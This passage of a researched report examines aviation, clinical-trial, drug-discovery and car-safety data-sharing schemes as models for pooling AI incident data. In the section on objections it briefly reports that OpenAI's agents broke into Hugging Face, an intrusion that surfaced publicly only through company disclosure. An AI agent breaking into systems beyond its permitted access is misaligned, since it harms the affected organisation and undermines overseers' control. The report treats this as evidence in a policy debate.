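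In 2022 a team from the FAA and industry, using analysis from ASIAS, assessed the risk of a collision there. Their work led to a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3° from the usual line. The angle adds roughly 1,600 feet between the two streams of traffic at five nautical miles out. In 2023 the FAA published a notice to tell pilots about the work.

ASIAS calls this the end of a decade-long effort, so the fix was slow even with pooled data. Its history also does not include alarm counts from before and after the change, which would be the natural way to show that the new approach worked.

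Other cases moved faster. ASIAS finished a study of terrain warnings in 2008, and CAST adopted safety measures based on it in 2009. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. These measures dealt with aircraft straying from their planned departure routes.

### Whether sharing made flying safer

McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, published by MITRE, gives the ASIAS data pool much of the credit for the US having the safest airspace in the world.

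The flight data pooled in ASIAS cannot have caused the best-known improvement in aviation safety, an 83% fall in the commercial fatal accident rate, because the fall came first. In 1997 a White House commission told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within a decade, and CAST adopted a matching goal of 80%. CAST reported the 83% fall in autumn 2007, when ASIAS was just starting, with seven airlines and no completed studies.

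Sharing in a looser sense could still have helped. ASRS had been running since 1976, and companies and regulators used CAST to study accidents together and agree on fixes. But other things changed too. The first ASIAS study used alerts from terrain-warning systems, so airlines had already installed equipment designed to prevent crashes like that of TWA 514. Cockpit crews were also training to work together better, and TCAS was in use. The White House goal followed two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people, and if the baseline gave much weight to that year, some improvement was likely anyway. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the 83% came from sharing.

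The effect of ASIAS on safety is even harder to measure after 2007, because fatal accidents were so rare. Suppose US airlines would have averaged two fatal accidents per decade without ASIAS, and that the pool halves this to one. Even if the pool did nothing, there would be about a 41% chance of at most one fatal accident in a decade, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the pool works. Comparing members with non-members would not help much either, since the airlines that stayed out probably differ in other ways, and members' fixes to charts and approaches also protect non-members.

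NASA is more modest about ASRS, acknowledging that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The evidence for both systems is strongest for individual hazards, where one can trace a report or a data pattern to a repainted marking or a new approach. Those fixes are worthwhile, but they don't show that pooling made flying several times safer.

### The warnings before the 2025 collision

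Like other incident counts, the number of voluntary reports does not give a rate. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now often receives 25 times as many, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. The number fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic. It also depends on how many people know about the system and are willing to fill in a form.

A collision near Washington showed that safety reports can miss a great deal and that instrument data achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Even at the route's maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the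 eastern shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below a landing jet.

NTSB chair Homendy (2026) presented the investigators' analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The investigators found warnings in several data sources that suggested very different levels of danger.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
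| Pilots' reports to their airlines' safety programmes | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| FAA radar data | Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers that pick up TCAS alarms | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| FAA risk-detection software | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

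Even by the strict 500-foot measure, radar detected nearly four encounters for each pilot report. The true gap could be larger because the radar figure covers only two helicopter routes, or smaller because pilots and controllers also filed reports in other systems.

Analysts can also calculate a rate from instrument data. The public radio station KBIA (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters during 944,179 commercial operations, or about one for every 62 operations. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

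ASIAS could obtain some of this information (the software's proximity data and the alarms from ground receivers) but did not actively monitor it. PSA Airlines was a member of ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports and TCAS alarms, but it could not see the FAA's proximity data. The Army was not a member. It had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

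The FAA's air traffic organisation had the widest access and still missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. A group of controllers at the airport had seen the danger without sophisticated analysis. After a near miss in 2013, they proposed moving or removing that section of the route, and later asked the FAA to mark the risky places on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA rejected the markings partly because hotspots were for aircraft moving on the ground.

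The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations, as part of the probable cause. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. FlightGlobal quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as calling the FAA's failure to act sooner "stronger than an oversight".

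Some allowance for hindsight is reasonable, because a busy airport where pilots routinely keep apart by sight will produce many encounters within a mile, and most of the 390 a month were probably not close to disaster. The FAA also had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, which made it hard to compare Washington with other airports. But the lack of a measure was a failure by the people who run the data systems, who could have chosen a threshold and tracked it. The NTSB has now recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

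Another recommendation is that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an airliner's alarm, and one that found out changed its procedures. Such notification is difficult for any pool that relies on de-identification, because the details needed to warn the other party would also expose the contributor. A custodian could keep the link between a record and its source for a limited time and pass on warnings itself, but contributors would have to trust the custodian more than pilots need to trust NASA.

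The FAA closed the relevant section of the helicopter route in March 2025. Yet in November 2026, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that the airport's airspace still had safety gaps, including an unresolved conflict over the routes' altitude requirements.

### The case for copying aviation, and the objections

Higgins thinks the AI industry resembles early aviation, with each company working on safety mostly alone and reacting to failures after they happen. He proposes a body like CAST that would bring together AI companies, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button for reporting a bad answer to both the company and this body, which could also collect and analyse data from the AI systems.

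Accascina argues for something closer to ASRS, with a public institution that has no enforcement role. This is partly a criticism of SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed AI incident exchange, which would give governments only observer status. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. ASRS is a good precedent for this, since pilots at every airline can read its database and newsletter.

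Justin Philip Flores, a reader replying to Accascina, objected that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same after the security incidents of summer 2026. This seems right. Another problem is that the FAA can offer immunity because it has penalties to waive, while an AI regulator with few penalties has little to offer and cannot waive a private lawsuit. The FAA's immunity also covers individual licence holders, so its nearest equivalent in AI would be protection for engineers who report problems. A scheme for companies would be more like ASIAS, which attracts members by offering benchmarks and confidentiality.

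Flores also pointed out that controllers and military radar operators can see aircraft without anyone filing a report. AI has no equivalent form of monitoring. Hugging Face detected the intrusion when OpenAI's agents broke into it, but Flores complained that the public knew nothing of such incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina conceded this but said SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. The Washington collision shows that radar is not enough if nobody studies the data. But it also supports Flores's point, because investigators could later count the encounters from records that the Army did not control. For most AI failures, the developer or deployer holds the comparable evidence in its own logs.

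The most important objection for the design of a pool is that aviation is much more uniform than AI. Pilots train to common standards, speak to controllers in set phrases and fly a limited number of aircraft types to the same airports. A confusing chart for one airport endangers every airline that lands there, and altitude means the same thing in each airline's data. AI systems write software, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and a failure in one of these uses may have no relevance to the others. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, address this by proposing a standard set of information for all AI incidents, with room for the needs of each field. They also warn that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, and recommend making some reports compulsory.

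The objection is strong against a single pool for all AI incidents but weaker against a pool for one type of use. Coding agents, for example, run similar tools on similar files, and Wang and colleagues found in tests that models from different developers share some failures.

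## Clinical trial repositories and drug companies' joint models

The airlines in ASIAS share flight data with each other, whereas drug companies began by sharing clinical trial data with outsiders, mostly academics who want to check a company's results or combine several trials to answer a new question. Ten companies later trained prediction models together on secret data about their compounds, without showing each other the data.

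### Why drug companies opened their trials

The published report of a drug trial mostly gives averages for each treatment group. Patient-level data include a record for every participant, so another team can redo the analysis or look for side effects that don't show up in the averages. Companies used to keep these records private and could choose which results to publish.

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The suit alleged that GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data to make its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) look safe and effective for depressed children, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. GSK had to post the results of all its sponsored trials online. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used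 those postings to analyse the company's unpublished trials along with the published ones.

In November 2010, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, also decided to share the documents it received from companies. According to *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022), the agency has published clinical reports on drugs submitted for approval since January 2015. It also planned to publish the patient-level data, but by 2022 it had not set a date, and its move to the Netherlands after Brexit had put the work on hold.

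In 2013 the main US and European drug industry associations committed to sharing trial data, provided that sharing protected patients' privacy, respected national regulatory systems and preserved the incentive to invest in research. The last condition allows a company to withhold data that might help a rival. An audit cited by Siebert and colleagues found data available for only 9 of 61 company-sponsored trials published in leading medical journals in the second half of 2015.

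Many companies now take requests for trial data through shared platforms. Applied Clinical Trials' *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017) reported that one platform, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, offered trials from 13 companies and had received 335 requests. Johnson & Johnson funds the YODA Project at Yale University, which has handled requests for the company's trials since October 2014. Project Data Sphere specialises in cancer trials. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes Vivli, a non-profit that opened its platform in July 2018, as the largest clinical trial repository in the world. Vivli (2026) listed 8,711 trials from 59 contributors on 1 October 2026, with 6.37 million participants in total.

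Most of the trials on offer are no longer commercially sensitive. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports that researchers asked Johnson & Johnson about more than 200 trials in the project's first few years, and that the company could make 124 available. It usually declined because the trial was an early study in healthy volunteers, was still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, or tested a drug that regulators had not yet approved.

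### One request from proposal to paper

*Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials* (2026) used a repository to combine patient-level data from nine rival companies, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Sanofi. The study compared survival and side effects in men and women with cancer. None of the companies could have done this with its own trials alone.

Such a team starts by searching the platform's catalogue and submitting a research proposal. YODA posts the proposal online, so anyone can later compare the paper with the original plan. The proposal then goes through a review. According to Vivli's *Data Request Overview*, each contributor's own requirements govern the review, so a request for nine companies' data may have to satisfy several sets of rules.

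ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com has a more uniform process, which *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes in three stages. Staff at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, check the proposal, the companies that own the data review it, and then it goes to an independent panel. The panel is meant to reassure researchers that a company cannot reject a proposal just because the results might embarrass it, but the company still has a chance to object before the panel sees the proposal.

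If the reviewers approve, the researchers sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits what they may do with the data. They then work in a secure research environment, a remote workspace that keeps the data on the platform's computers. If the contributor permits it, they can download the data instead.

The contributors' control seems to end there. The cancer paper states that Vivli did not approve it and that neither Vivli nor the companies are responsible for its contents. The paper's YODA project number dates from 2022, so the whole process probably took about four years.

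### How much researchers get and use

Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (November 2022) reported about 621 requests, of which Vivli had approved 342 and denied 62. By October 2026 there were 2,233 requests, with 1,054 approved and 281 denied. Researchers had withdrawn 865, about three times as many as the contributors had turned down. (The totals for each outcome overlap somewhat, since they add up to more than 2,233.) Outright refusal is therefore not the main obstacle, although some researchers may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal or got tired of waiting.

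Two audits differ widely on how easy it is to obtain trial data. In one, Siebert and colleagues randomly chose 62 of the main trials behind drugs that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019, and asked the sponsors for the data. They received data for ten. The median wait was 253 days, and a quarter of the waits exceeded 469 days.

The newer audit, *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* (2025), had far more success. It requested 86 datasets already listed in 15 repositories and obtained 76. Five of the nine rejections came from data owners who did not accept the study's purpose. Three datasets were not yet available, and one owner never replied.

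The gap probably comes from how the teams chose their trials. Repositories supply data from most of the trials they list, but they do not list many of those that matter most to regulators and patients. Similarly, if the members of an AI pool chose which incidents to contribute, the pool could grant nearly every request and still lack the most important records.

Siebert and colleagues reanalysed the ten trials they received without first looking at the published results, and reached the same conclusions on all 23 main outcomes. This is reassuring about those ten, but it is weak evidence about the other 52, because a company with something to hide has less reason to send its data.

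Much of the listed data has also gone unused. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites a review of three early repositories in which researchers had requested only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets. It also cites low publication rates, from 6.5% of requests at Vivli to 18.6% at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. The explanations include poor data quality, trial designs that do not suit the new question, and too little documentation to tell what the trial's staff measured or when. Some researchers also lack the tools to analyse the data.

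Those publication rates are out of date. Vivli now counts 646 papers, or about 29 for every 100 requests. The rate has risen partly because the early requests have had time to produce results. Vivli also reports that researchers have accessed 5,566 trials, which is nearly two thirds of the catalogue if each trial is counted once, and less if popular trials are counted several times.

Few researchers use the data to check a company's work. When Siebert and colleagues looked at 88 published outputs from the three largest platforms, only three were reanalyses of the original trial. One agreed with the first publication, one suggested that the first publication had overestimated the treatment's benefit, and one contradicted the first publication.

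### What the records of Study 329 showed

That third reanalysis concerned Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, ran it at 12 North American centres in the 1990s. The investigators randomly assigned 275 patients to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

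In 2013 a group of researchers invited drug companies to correct trials they had misreported, and offered to correct the trials themselves if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329. An outside team sent the company a plan for a reanalysis in October 2013, got its approval in December and published *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) in September 2015.

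They began with the trial's protocol, which lists the outcomes the investigators had promised, before seeing any results, to measure. The main one was the change in a standard depression score, and under the protocol, a difference of four points was large enough to matter to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The drop on paroxetine was 1.6 points larger than on placebo, and differences as large as those among the three groups would arise by chance about one time in five if the drugs had no effect. None of the other outcomes in the protocol showed a significant benefit either.

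The 2001 paper had reported significant benefits on four outcomes, none of which was in the protocol. GSK's internal report on the trial compared the groups on 28 measures. If a drug has no effect, testing 28 measures at the usual 5% level will still produce 1.4 apparent effects on average, so it matters a lot whether the investigators chose their measures in advance. According to the internal report, the extra outcomes came from an analysis plan dating from about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan but did not get it.

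The harms were harder to reconstruct because the company had translated the investigators' notes into standard terms using its own dictionary, in which suicidal thoughts and behaviour came under "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the notes with the dictionary that US regulators now use, which has terms for suicidal ideation and attempted suicide. They did this before adding the drug names, so that their expectations could not influence the coding. They found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and other serious harms, in the paroxetine group.

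The team also wanted to check the notes against the original case files, about 77,000 pages. GSK made these available only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that effectively one person had to read them. The team settled for 93 of the 275 files, choosing patients who had dropped out or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The files still contained harms that had never reached the company's listings: 23 for paroxetine, 17 for imipramine and 10 for placebo. About half of the paroxetine harms were psychiatric.

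The findings on harms call for some caution. Le Noury and colleagues did not run statistical tests on them, and the files they read were not a random sample. One member of the team had been an expert witness against GSK, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. But these objections hardly affect the finding that the drug did not work, because the team's efficacy figures matched those in GSK's internal report.

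The problem was already public before the reanalysis. In 2012, GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about it. The reanalysis used patient records to show more exactly what had gone wrong, including which word had concealed the suicidal events.

The journal has not retracted the 2001 paper. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, while the journal's review was still open, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). As with the helicopter route in Washington, the data were available,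 but their availability did not require anyone to act on them.

### How ten rivals trained a model together

A company loses little commercially when academics study an old trial. Sharing its early laboratory records is riskier, because they cover compounds it has not yet patented. MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022, let ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, learn from each other's laboratory records without seeing them.

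The companies wanted models that use a molecule's structure to predict its results in assays, which are laboratory tests that check, for example, whether it blocks a certain protein or damages cells. Good predictions save money because chemists can skip molecules that are likely to fail. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that the combined data held more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays. Most of the measurements came from quick, rough screening tests. About 100 million were the more careful measurements that the companies mainly wanted to predict.

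*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system used federated learning, a form of federated analysis in which members train a model together without moving their data. The model had a "trunk" shared by all ten companies and a separate "head" for each company. The trunk converted a molecule's structure into a list of numbers, which each head used to predict the results of its company's own assays. The heads stayed private because a company's assays could reveal which diseases it was working on.

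In each round of training, every company ran a batch of its molecules through the model and calculated how to adjust the model's internal settings to reduce its errors. It applied the adjustments for its own head directly and sent those for the trunk to a central server, which added up all ten sets and returned the total. Every company then used the total to update its copy of the trunk in the same way. A typical run went through the data about 20 times.

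In the project's tests, an attacker who saw one company's adjustments could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a given compound. The companies therefore disguised their adjustments with a method called secure aggregation.

Suppose three companies want to add the adjustments 5, −2 and 4. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If A and B pick 31, A and C pick 12, and B and C pick 50, the server receives:

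- from A, 5 + 31 + 12 = 48
- from B, −2 − 31 + 50 = 17
- from C, 4 − 12 − 50 = −58

These numbers add up to 7, the correct total, but no one can work out a sender's contribution from its number alone. In MELLODDY, each company also added another secret number that the server did not have, so the server could not read the total either.

A member could still work out that somebody in the group had trained on a particular compound, though not who. If one company left, the others could compare the totals before and after and trace compounds to it. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. They rejected differential privacy, which adds random noise to provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it made the predictions too inaccurate. An outside firm audited the system's security, and at least three of the companies had to review every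 later change to the code.

### Small gains and an unequal bargain

All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the improvements were modest. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they are.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores as 0.6 to 0.8 for classification and 0.3 to 0.4 for estimation, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.70 on classification would therefore have reached about 0.712, and one that started at 0.35 on estimation about 0.363. The joint models could also make confident predictions for a wider range of molecules, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the later review.

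The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for predicting how the body absorbs and clears a drug, probably because every company needs this information whatever disease it is working on, so the companies' data have more in common. Adding data kept helping, but by less and less.

The project cost €18.4 million, of which the EU contributed up to €8 million, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Project "MELLODDY" data sheet*, a copy of EU records. Computing in the third and largest year cost $1.19 million. Even if every year had cost that much, computing would have been less than a fifth of the total. Much of the rest presumably paid for staff to put ten companies' records into one format and run a system in which only a company's own employee could log in to fix a fault on its side.

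Companies that contributed a lot of data got little out of it, while those that contributed a little got more, according to Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist quoted in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). Credit bureaus use reciprocity to prevent this, but they can see what each lender sends, whereas secure aggregation hides what each company contributes. In principle, one could measure a company's contribution by training models with and without its data in every possible combination of members, but ten companies would require 1,023 combinations.

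Newer projects try to choose their members more carefully. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use some of Lilly's prediction models if they let Lilly train the models on their data through federated learning. Amsen reports that Lilly interviews applicants about the quality of their science and that, by April 2026, it had accepted about 50 of the more than 600 companies that applied. Five companies are also running a federated pilot called FAITE for drugs such as antibodies.

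For AI companies, federated learning looks attractive because they too have logs they do not want rivals to read (the privacy of the people in those logs is a separate problem). They could use it to train a shared detector for known failures or to add up failure counts. It would be a poor way to investigate a failure that nobody has defined yet. Le Noury and colleagues found the hidden suicidal events by reading individual records and noticing that the company's label did not fit. A system that returned only totals would have counted those events under "emotional lability".

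MELLODDY also relied on its members to submit honest data. Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that no company would submit false data, since doing so would probably damage its own model more than anyone else's. This assumption is reasonable when every member wants accurate predictions, but it would not hold for a pool that publishes a safety score for each member, because a company could then improve its score by leaving out its failures.

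Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, now wonders whether companies should skip the complicated federated learning and pay jointly for new public data. He regards the narrow range of molecules in old company records as the bottleneck. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, in which several drug companies, universities and technology firms are measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. AI companies could similarly pay for new test cases and keep their own logs private, but they could not safely publish the cases because developers could train models on them.

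## Carmakers that pool data to test driver assistance

Carmakers in the US pool data to find out whether features they have already sold prevent crashes, whereas the drug companies pooled data to build better prediction models. The carmakers' scheme is therefore the closest precedent for testing deployed AI systems. The features include automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something, and lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane.

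In 2018, carmakers and the regulator NHTSA set up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), modeled on ASIAS. MITRE is again the custodian. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, 13 carmakers have contributed data over the years, including Toyota, Ford, General Motors, Tesla and Volkswagen. The participating companies account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the US.

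### What the carmakers give and what they get

Each carmaker gives MITRE a list of the cars it has sold, with their vehicle identification numbers. The list shows when the company built and sold each car, whether it went to a private buyer or a fleet, and which driver-assistance features it left the factory with. Carmakers use different names for similar features, so MITRE works with each of them to translate the lists into standard terms.

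The crash records are police reports. NHTSA supplies them for most of the states, and Michigan supplies its own. The reports contain the same identification numbers, so MITRE can look up the features of each car that crashed. It first has to make the reports consistent, because some states record the point of impact as an hour on a clock face while others use phrases such as "rear – left".

Since the police record the crashes, carmakers cannot improve their results by leaving out failures. A company could still misstate which cars have automatic braking, but anyone with access to the cars could check. Using police records is a big advantage over relying on members to report their own mistakes, but most uses of AI have no equivalent.

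In return, every member receives combined results, and each carmaker also receives a private benchmark of its own vehicles against the rest. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that the government sees only the combined results. The US Department of Transportation pays for the partnership, so carmakers contribute staff time but no money. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote each, and decisions must be unanimous.

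The partnership between carmakers and a regulator uses an independent custodian because of its members' competitive and regulatory relationships, according to Aukema, Berman and colleagues in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. A binding charter and legal agreements also limit what anyone may do with the data.

### How the January 2025 study worked

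PARTS's main study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), matched data from nine carmakers on 98 million vehicles with police data on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. This produced records of 7.7 million vehicles in crashes, of which 2.1 million were in types of crash relevant to the study.

The data did not include mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of cars is on the road by counting crashes that the feature being tested should not affect. Automatic braking can stop a car from hitting the one in front, but it cannot stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. The number of times cars with automatic braking are hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much they drive in traffic.

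In the study's data, cars with automatic braking ran into the car in front 115,248 times and got hit from behind 364,432 times. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350. The apparent reduction in crashes is

1 − (115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) ≈ 0.58

or 58%. This is too high, because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for the car's model year and type, the driver's age and gender, the weather, the speed limit and several other factors, which brought the estimate down to 49%.

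The table applies the same simple calculation to the study's counts for the other features and compares it with the published estimates.

| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction before adjustment | Published estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle in front | 58% | 49% (48% to 50%) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | 26% | 9% (3% to 14%) |
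| Lane departure warning only | Single vehicle leaving the road | 8% | 2% (−1% to 5%) |
| Warning and lane keeping | Single vehicle leaving the road | 32% | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Single vehicle leaving the road | 40% | 4% (1% to 8%) |

The adjustments remove about a sixth of the apparent benefit of automatic braking but nine tenths of the apparent benefit of the full set of lane features. To make them, the researchers assumed that the general improvement in newer cars continued at the rate they saw from 2015 to 2019, because few cars from model year 2020 onwards lack these features. If that assumption is wrong, automatic braking would almost certainly still look very useful, but the small lane results could change a lot. The confidence intervals do not cover this possibility.

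Warnings alone had no clear effect on cars leaving the road. The lane results may be weak because drivers switch the features off. The study's data showed only whether a car had a feature, so its estimates of the feature's benefit include drivers who never use it.

The choice of comparison crash could also bias the result. If cars that brake suddenly get hit from behind more often, the method will overestimate how much they drive and so exaggerate the benefit of automatic braking. A later PARTS study provides a check because it had mileage for individual vehicles. According to NHTSA's summary, it estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the method based on crashes alone. An AI pool without usage counts could try to estimate usage in a similar way, by counting events that a safeguard should not affect, such as network failures during agents' sessions, but it would need the same kind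 of check.

### What the larger pool added

Aukema and colleagues had already found the same 49% figure in the partnership's first effectiveness study, which covered 47 million vehicles and 13 states. Researchers using a single carmaker's data had also found large benefits. For the most common crashes, a big carmaker probably has enough data of its own.

Pooling made more difference for pedestrian braking. The first study detected no effect, while the second, with nearly three times as much data, found the 9% reduction. Even the second study had only 4,168 cases in which a car with the feature hit a pedestrian or other non-motorist, an average of about 460 per carmaker. An effect this small would be very hard to find in one company's records.

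With more data, the estimated benefit of the lane-keeping features fell by roughly half. The first study had estimated that they prevented 8% to 9% of crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road.

The larger pool also let PARTS look for conditions in which automatic braking works less well. It was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and for older drivers. Its effectiveness fell by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. It also seemed less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, although there were fewer of those crashes to study.

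Carmakers also supplied the results of braking tests from NHTSA's safety ratings programme. In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches one travelling at 20 mph and must brake without help from the driver. Automatic braking prevented fewer real crashes in models that failed this test than in equipped cars overall. This is some evidence that the test measures something useful, but models with missing results did better than average, and the researchers advise caution about that group. AI developers can rarely check a shared test this way, because they would need test scores and real-world failure rates for the same systems.

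The study found that automatic braking prevented 46% of the relevant crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. This improvement should not be credited to PARTS, which published its first effectiveness study in November 2022. The newest cars in the data left the factory by July 2023, so their designers had little time to learn from that first study.

### Later studies of injuries and remaining crashes

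The partnership then used the same data to study injuries. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) estimated that automatic braking prevented 55.3% of front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries, compared with 49.1% of all front-to-rear crashes. This suggests that the feature is at least as good at preventing the more serious crashes.

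The evidence was weaker for the other features. Pedestrian braking reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by an estimated 7.9% and those with serious or fatal injuries by an estimated 10.0%, but there were too few severe crashes to be confident in these figures. Lane keeping with a warning prevented an estimated 9.2% of road departures with moderate or worse injuries, and adding lane centring raised this to 10.6%. Both estimates are about double those for all road departures, although the differences between injury levels were not statistically significant. Warnings alone again had no clear effect.

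A separate NHTSA study of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 is more favourable to lane keeping. It found that models with the feature were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

The newest analysis, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), came out in August and looked at the crashes that still happen. On dry roads, 20.6% of the cars that ran into another vehicle had automatic braking, compared with 38.2% of the cars that were hit. On ice or frost, the figures were 30.5% and 36.0%. The much smaller gap suggests that the feature helps less on ice, which is plausible because tyres have less grip.

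The researchers do not treat this as a measurement of effectiveness, partly because they did not account for regional differences in how many cars have the feature. It is also unclear why 29.3% of the cars that hit pedestrians and other non-motorists aged 15 to 19 had pedestrian braking, compared with 24.0% of those that hit people aged 20 to 64. Teenagers might step out more suddenly, giving the sensors less time, or the difference might have nothing to do with the brakes. These findings are most useful as a list of situations to test next, and AI companies could use pooled failures in the same way.

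### What the partnership keeps private

PARTS combines carmakers' data and does not publish results by brand or model. It includes a type of vehicle, such as minivans, only if at least three companies contribute models of that type. This protects the contributors, but someone choosing between two cars cannot learn from the results which one has the better brakes.

The average could hide a bad system. Suppose nine carmakers have equal numbers of cars, and automatic braking prevents 54% of the relevant crashes for eight of them but only 9% for the ninth. The average is 49%, the same as the study found. The ninth carmaker could learn of the problem from its private benchmark, but its customers and NHTSA could not learn of it from PARTS. The other carmakers could not publish the result without the ninth's consent, because decisions must be unanimous.

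This secrecy probably explains why so many rivals take part, and the public gets reliable averages it might not otherwise have. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) reports that NHTSA was using the findings to inform new rules and that carmakers were using them to improve their vehicles. The second claim is hard to check because outsiders cannot see whether a company with a poor benchmark did anything about it.

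### Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA also runs a compulsory scheme that identifies the companies. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems, which can steer and control a car's speed while the driver watches the road.

The current version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag, among other triggers. NHTSA gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes and requires monthly reports of other crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems. The previous version allowed one day for the first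 report on many serious crashes.

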